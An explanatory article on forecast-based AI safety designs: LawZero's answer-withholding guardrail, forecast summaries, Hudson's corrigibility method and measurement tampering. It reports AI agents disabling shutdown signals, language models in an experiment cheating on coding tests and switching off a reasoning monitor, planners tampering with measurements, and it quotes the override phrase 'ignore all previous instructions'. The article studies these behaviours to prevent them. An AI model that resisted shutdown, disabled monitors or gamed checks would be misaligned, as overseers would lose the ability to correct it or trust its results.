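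The designers decide in advance which outcomes count as harmful. If releasing the figure would raise the risk by more than a set threshold, the user gets a "no prediction" symbol instead.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer. The example doesn't include the risk of harm if the system stays silent, although the decision depends on it. If that risk were 1%, answering would raise it by 29 percentage points. If it were 29% because the user already had other help, answering would raise it by one point, and a system with a two-point threshold would release the answer. Comparing the two risks lets the system answer questions about dangers that already exist, such as an epidemic,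 as long as its answers don't make them worse.

The guardrail relies on conditional forecasts for two actions, releasing and withholding an answer, and developers again observe only the result of the action taken. If the guardrail overestimates the danger, it withholds the answer and nobody discovers the mistake. Underestimates may also take a long time to detect. Suppose it forecasts a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm from each answer of a certain type, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 such answers, there is still a 37% chance that no harm has occurred. Developers would need about 30,000 harmless answers to be 95% confident that the true chance was below 1 in 10,000. The harm might also occur months later, with nothing to link it to the answer.

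LawZero's article doesn't explain how developers would notice such errors. Training would penalise them only slightly, and only if the data contained relevant cases. Underestimating this risk tenfold worsens the average Brier score by less than 0.000001 and the average logarithmic score by only 0.0014. If developers traced a disaster to a released answer, the strict form of consequence-invariance would stop them from using that finding to retrain the model or choose its successor. They could test the guardrail on past accidents left out of the training data, but the worst possible disasters have few precedents.

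A threshold for each answer can also miss a danger that builds up over a conversation. If the limit is one percentage point, a user could get 40 answers that each add half a point. The program would need a forecast of the combined effect of everything it had told that user, and it might fail to detect that several accounts belonged to the same person.

LawZero expects familiar jailbreaks to work less well on this design, but says this needs more study. The predictor's training data distinguish established facts from things people have said, so it should treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that someone wrote those words. Even if this protects the guardrail from manipulative wording, it could still make mistakes about chemistry.

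### Letting people choose

Instead of rewarding or blocking another system, people could read the forecasts and choose a plan themselves. But a full forecast can be very large. Ten yes-or-no facts about the future have 1,024 possible combinations, so comparing five plans would involve more than 5,000 probabilities. Hudson thinks people begin to struggle with around ten outcomes. They would need a summary, and the summary could determine which plan they choose.

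| Outcome | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 30% | 60% |
| Survival with severe brain damage | 50% | 5% |
| Death | 20% | 35% |

An accurate summary that gives only survival rates favours plan A, 80% to 65%, but many patients who saw the whole table would choose plan B.

This adds to Oesterheld's worry that predictors will look for plans with attractive forecasts. He notes that people make systematic mistakes about risk, which a predictor could exploit more easily because of the size of the forecasts. He also points out that predictors have little reason to think about plans nobody will choose. In his example, someone is choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. A predictor needs to think about mud only enough to be sure that a rival can't win by recommending it. This saves effort when the rejected option is bad, but a good plan that looks bad at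 first would get just as little thought.

Hudson has suggested using a debate to decide how to group the outcomes. One AI system proposes a few groups with shared features, another proposes further divisions, and they take turns. Ideally, the first system would offer the fewest groups for which no further division would change the person's choice. In the table above, "survival" and "death" would not be enough, because dividing survival into two groups could change the choice from plan A to plan B.

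Both debaters work from the same forecast, so they can't make up facts to win and can only choose which ones to show. Hudson would use separate models for the debate and the forecasts, so that training a model to win arguments doesn't affect the probabilities. However, a division can also change someone's mind for a bad reason. Splitting death into ten vivid causes might put a patient off plan B, even though its risk of death is still 35%. The debate would end with a description that further divisions couldn't overturn, but that description might not lead to a good decision.

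### Agents that accept correction

Developers often need to change an AI agent's goal, for example because they specified it badly. Most goals give the agent a reason to resist being changed or shut down, since either would make it less likely to achieve its current goal. A *corrigible* goal gives the agent no reason to avoid changes made through designated channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses conditional forecasts to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one.

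Suppose a robot delivers medicine in a hospital. The direct route passes a station where staff have a 50% chance of asking it to shut down. The robot could first take a detour to disable the station's signal. It gets a reward of 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for taking the detour. If the robot has to obey every request, its expected reward is 5 for the direct route and 9 for the detour, so it disables the signal. If the developers instead give it a reward of 20 for shutting down, it has a reason to wait at the station until somebody asks.

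Hudson's method lets the robot refuse a request without penalty. A predictor then forecasts how much reward each action would bring if the robot refused all requests. The robot immediately receives the forecast reward, whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus (1 in the table) if it accepts. It cares only about this immediate reward, so it loses nothing by giving up later deliveries.

| Robot's choice | Expected reward under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
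|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the signal, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

The robot now takes the direct route and shuts down if asked. It has no reason to provoke a shutdown request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to shut down, whether or not anyone asks.

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until a request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that an action has the same effects under either goal. When requests have no effect, no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard. The result also requires that blocking requests by other means have at least a slight downside for the robot. If it could disable the signal with no downside, it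 would have no reason to leave it on.

The reward depends on a forecast of what would happen if the robot refused, but the trained robot no longer refuses. Ordinary deliveries supply much of the data, because accepting and refusing have the same result when no request arrives. In the blog post *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, Hudson says that the system must still refuse some requests in training, so that the forecasts stay based on real outcomes. Hudson conjectures that the share of refusals could fall toward zero over time. Hudson also explains that the system must have a real ability to refuse, because if someone presses a button that reliably forces a shutdown, a forecast that assumes the system kept running has to rely on bizarre explanations.

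A dishonest predictor could undo the scheme. If it forecast 7 for the direct route instead of 10, that route would earn the robot 8, and disabling the signal would earn it 10. The robot would disable the signal, so nobody would test the false forecast. Hudson recognises that the predictor could gain by steering the agent toward predictable actions, and suggests zero-sum competition between two predictors to prevent this. People could supply the forecasts instead, but Hudson expects this to make the agent considerably less capable.

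In a simple grid world, Hudson trained small networks to reach a target past a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Agents trained with the new goal accepted shutdown in about 90% of 64 training runs, and no other training method led to acceptance in more than 10%. Agents that couldn't refuse usually learned to disable the requests instead. When the requests were already disabled, agents with the new goal reached the target in every run.

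A revision from August 2026 adds an experiment on three language models. The models were told to cheat on coding tests that they could not pass otherwise, and that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When they were told to avoid getting caught and given a way to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. The rate fell to 1% when they were told to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it. They still cheated successfully in 92% of cases, as intended, because the method changes whether an agent accepts correction, not what it pursues.

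This is weak evidence for the method. The prompt directly told the models not to disable the monitor, so the result may show only that they follow instructions. Nobody calculated forecasts of reward or trained the models on them. The grid-world experiments tested the mechanism itself, but with agents far too simple to understand their own training.

Hudson names further limits. The post assumes that agents are causal reasoners. Hudson thinks reinforcement learning probably produces such agents, but cannot yet guarantee that it will. An extended version penalises agents for creating other agents that resist correction, but it depends on a definition of "creating an agent" that nobody has supplied. An agent may also do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, or disable the channel by accident. The agent will accept harmful goals as readily as good ones, so much depends on who controls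 the designated channels.

### Forecasts of measurements

All of these uses require forecasts of what people care about. But developers score forecasts against measurements, which can be wrong. Suppose the hospital counts a patient as recovered if a blood test finds no infection. A new drug cures 10% of patients but hides the infection from the test in most of the others, so 95% test negative. An honest forecast of the test result will then give a 95% chance of a negative test.

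The predictor may know that the drug only hides the infection. But if the test was reliable in every training case, a model that learned to forecast test results would have earned the same score as one that learned to forecast recovery. When asked whether the patient will "really" recover, the first model may still forecast the test result. Researchers call getting a model to report what it knows about the underlying facts *eliciting latent knowledge*. Honest scoring doesn't solve this problem, because the 95% forecast is correct about the test result, which is what the hospital scores.

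Scientist AI's separation of facts from claims is partly meant to deal with this. In training, the model has to explain why someone wrote a statement, and one possible explanation is that the statement is true. People can then ask about the fact directly instead of asking what a person would say. Bengio's 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* claims that with enough data and computing power, such a system may withhold things it knows but will not state a falsehood with high confidence. To apply this to uncertain events, people would ask whether the probability of harm lies in a certain range. If the system wasn't confident that the risk was low enough, they would not take the action.

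Bengio accepts that this does not fully solve the problem. The claim describes a limit that no real system reaches, and it assumes that the model and its users mean the same thing by "harm". When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he couldn't rule out that the meanings of such statements would drift during training. He suggests checking them against an ordinary language model's understanding. This check could catch a model that misunderstands common words, but it would help less with new kinds of harm that the ordinary model doesn't understand either.

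The danger grows when another system, a planner, searches for actions with good forecasts, as with the system that could learn to fool its audits. The planner could propose the drug that hides infections or a change to the test, which researchers call *measurement tampering*. An honest predictor makes this easier because its forecasts accurately show which forms of tampering will work. To make tampering harder, the hospital could ask for forecasts of several independent measurements, such as the blood test, a scan and the patient's health a year later. The planner would then have to find an action that corrupts them all, though a very capable system might still manage it.

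Hudson's method for corrigible goals covers only part of this problem. Because the agent receives its reward before it acts, it can't increase that reward by changing its own goal or the forecast afterwards. It could still choose an action because the forecast predicts favourable measurements. Hudson's post says that people could then correct the agent, since it would accept the correction. But they would first have to notice the tampering, and the agent has corrupted the measurements they would normally check.

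### Predictors that think they are in a simulation

A predictor's beliefs about its own situation can also distort an honest forecast. If it concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose operator controls what it will observe next, it will forecast what the operator would show it. That may be very different from what would happen in a real hospital.

Suppose the predictor puts a 90% chance on being in a simulation whose owner wants people to choose treatment 2. It expects the simulation to show every patient recovering under treatment 2 and none under treatment 1. In the other 10% of cases, it expects the usual recovery rates of 50% and 25%.

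| Treatment | If simulated | If real | Honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 100% | 25% | 92.5% |

The predictor reports exactly what it believes, but the hospital still chooses the wrong treatment. A different scoring rule wouldn't help, since the predictor already expects these forecasts to score best. Competition between two predictors wouldn't help either if both held the same belief, as two copies of one model probably would.

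On routine questions, experience would correct the mistake. If three-quarters of the patients on treatment 2 died, the predictor would have strong evidence against this kind of simulation. But it might expect a simulator to copy reality on routine questions and interfere only with an important decision, such as whether to give an AI system control of a power grid. The hospital's patients would then provide no evidence either way, and the predictor could forecast thousands of ordinary outcomes very accurately and still be wrong about that decision.
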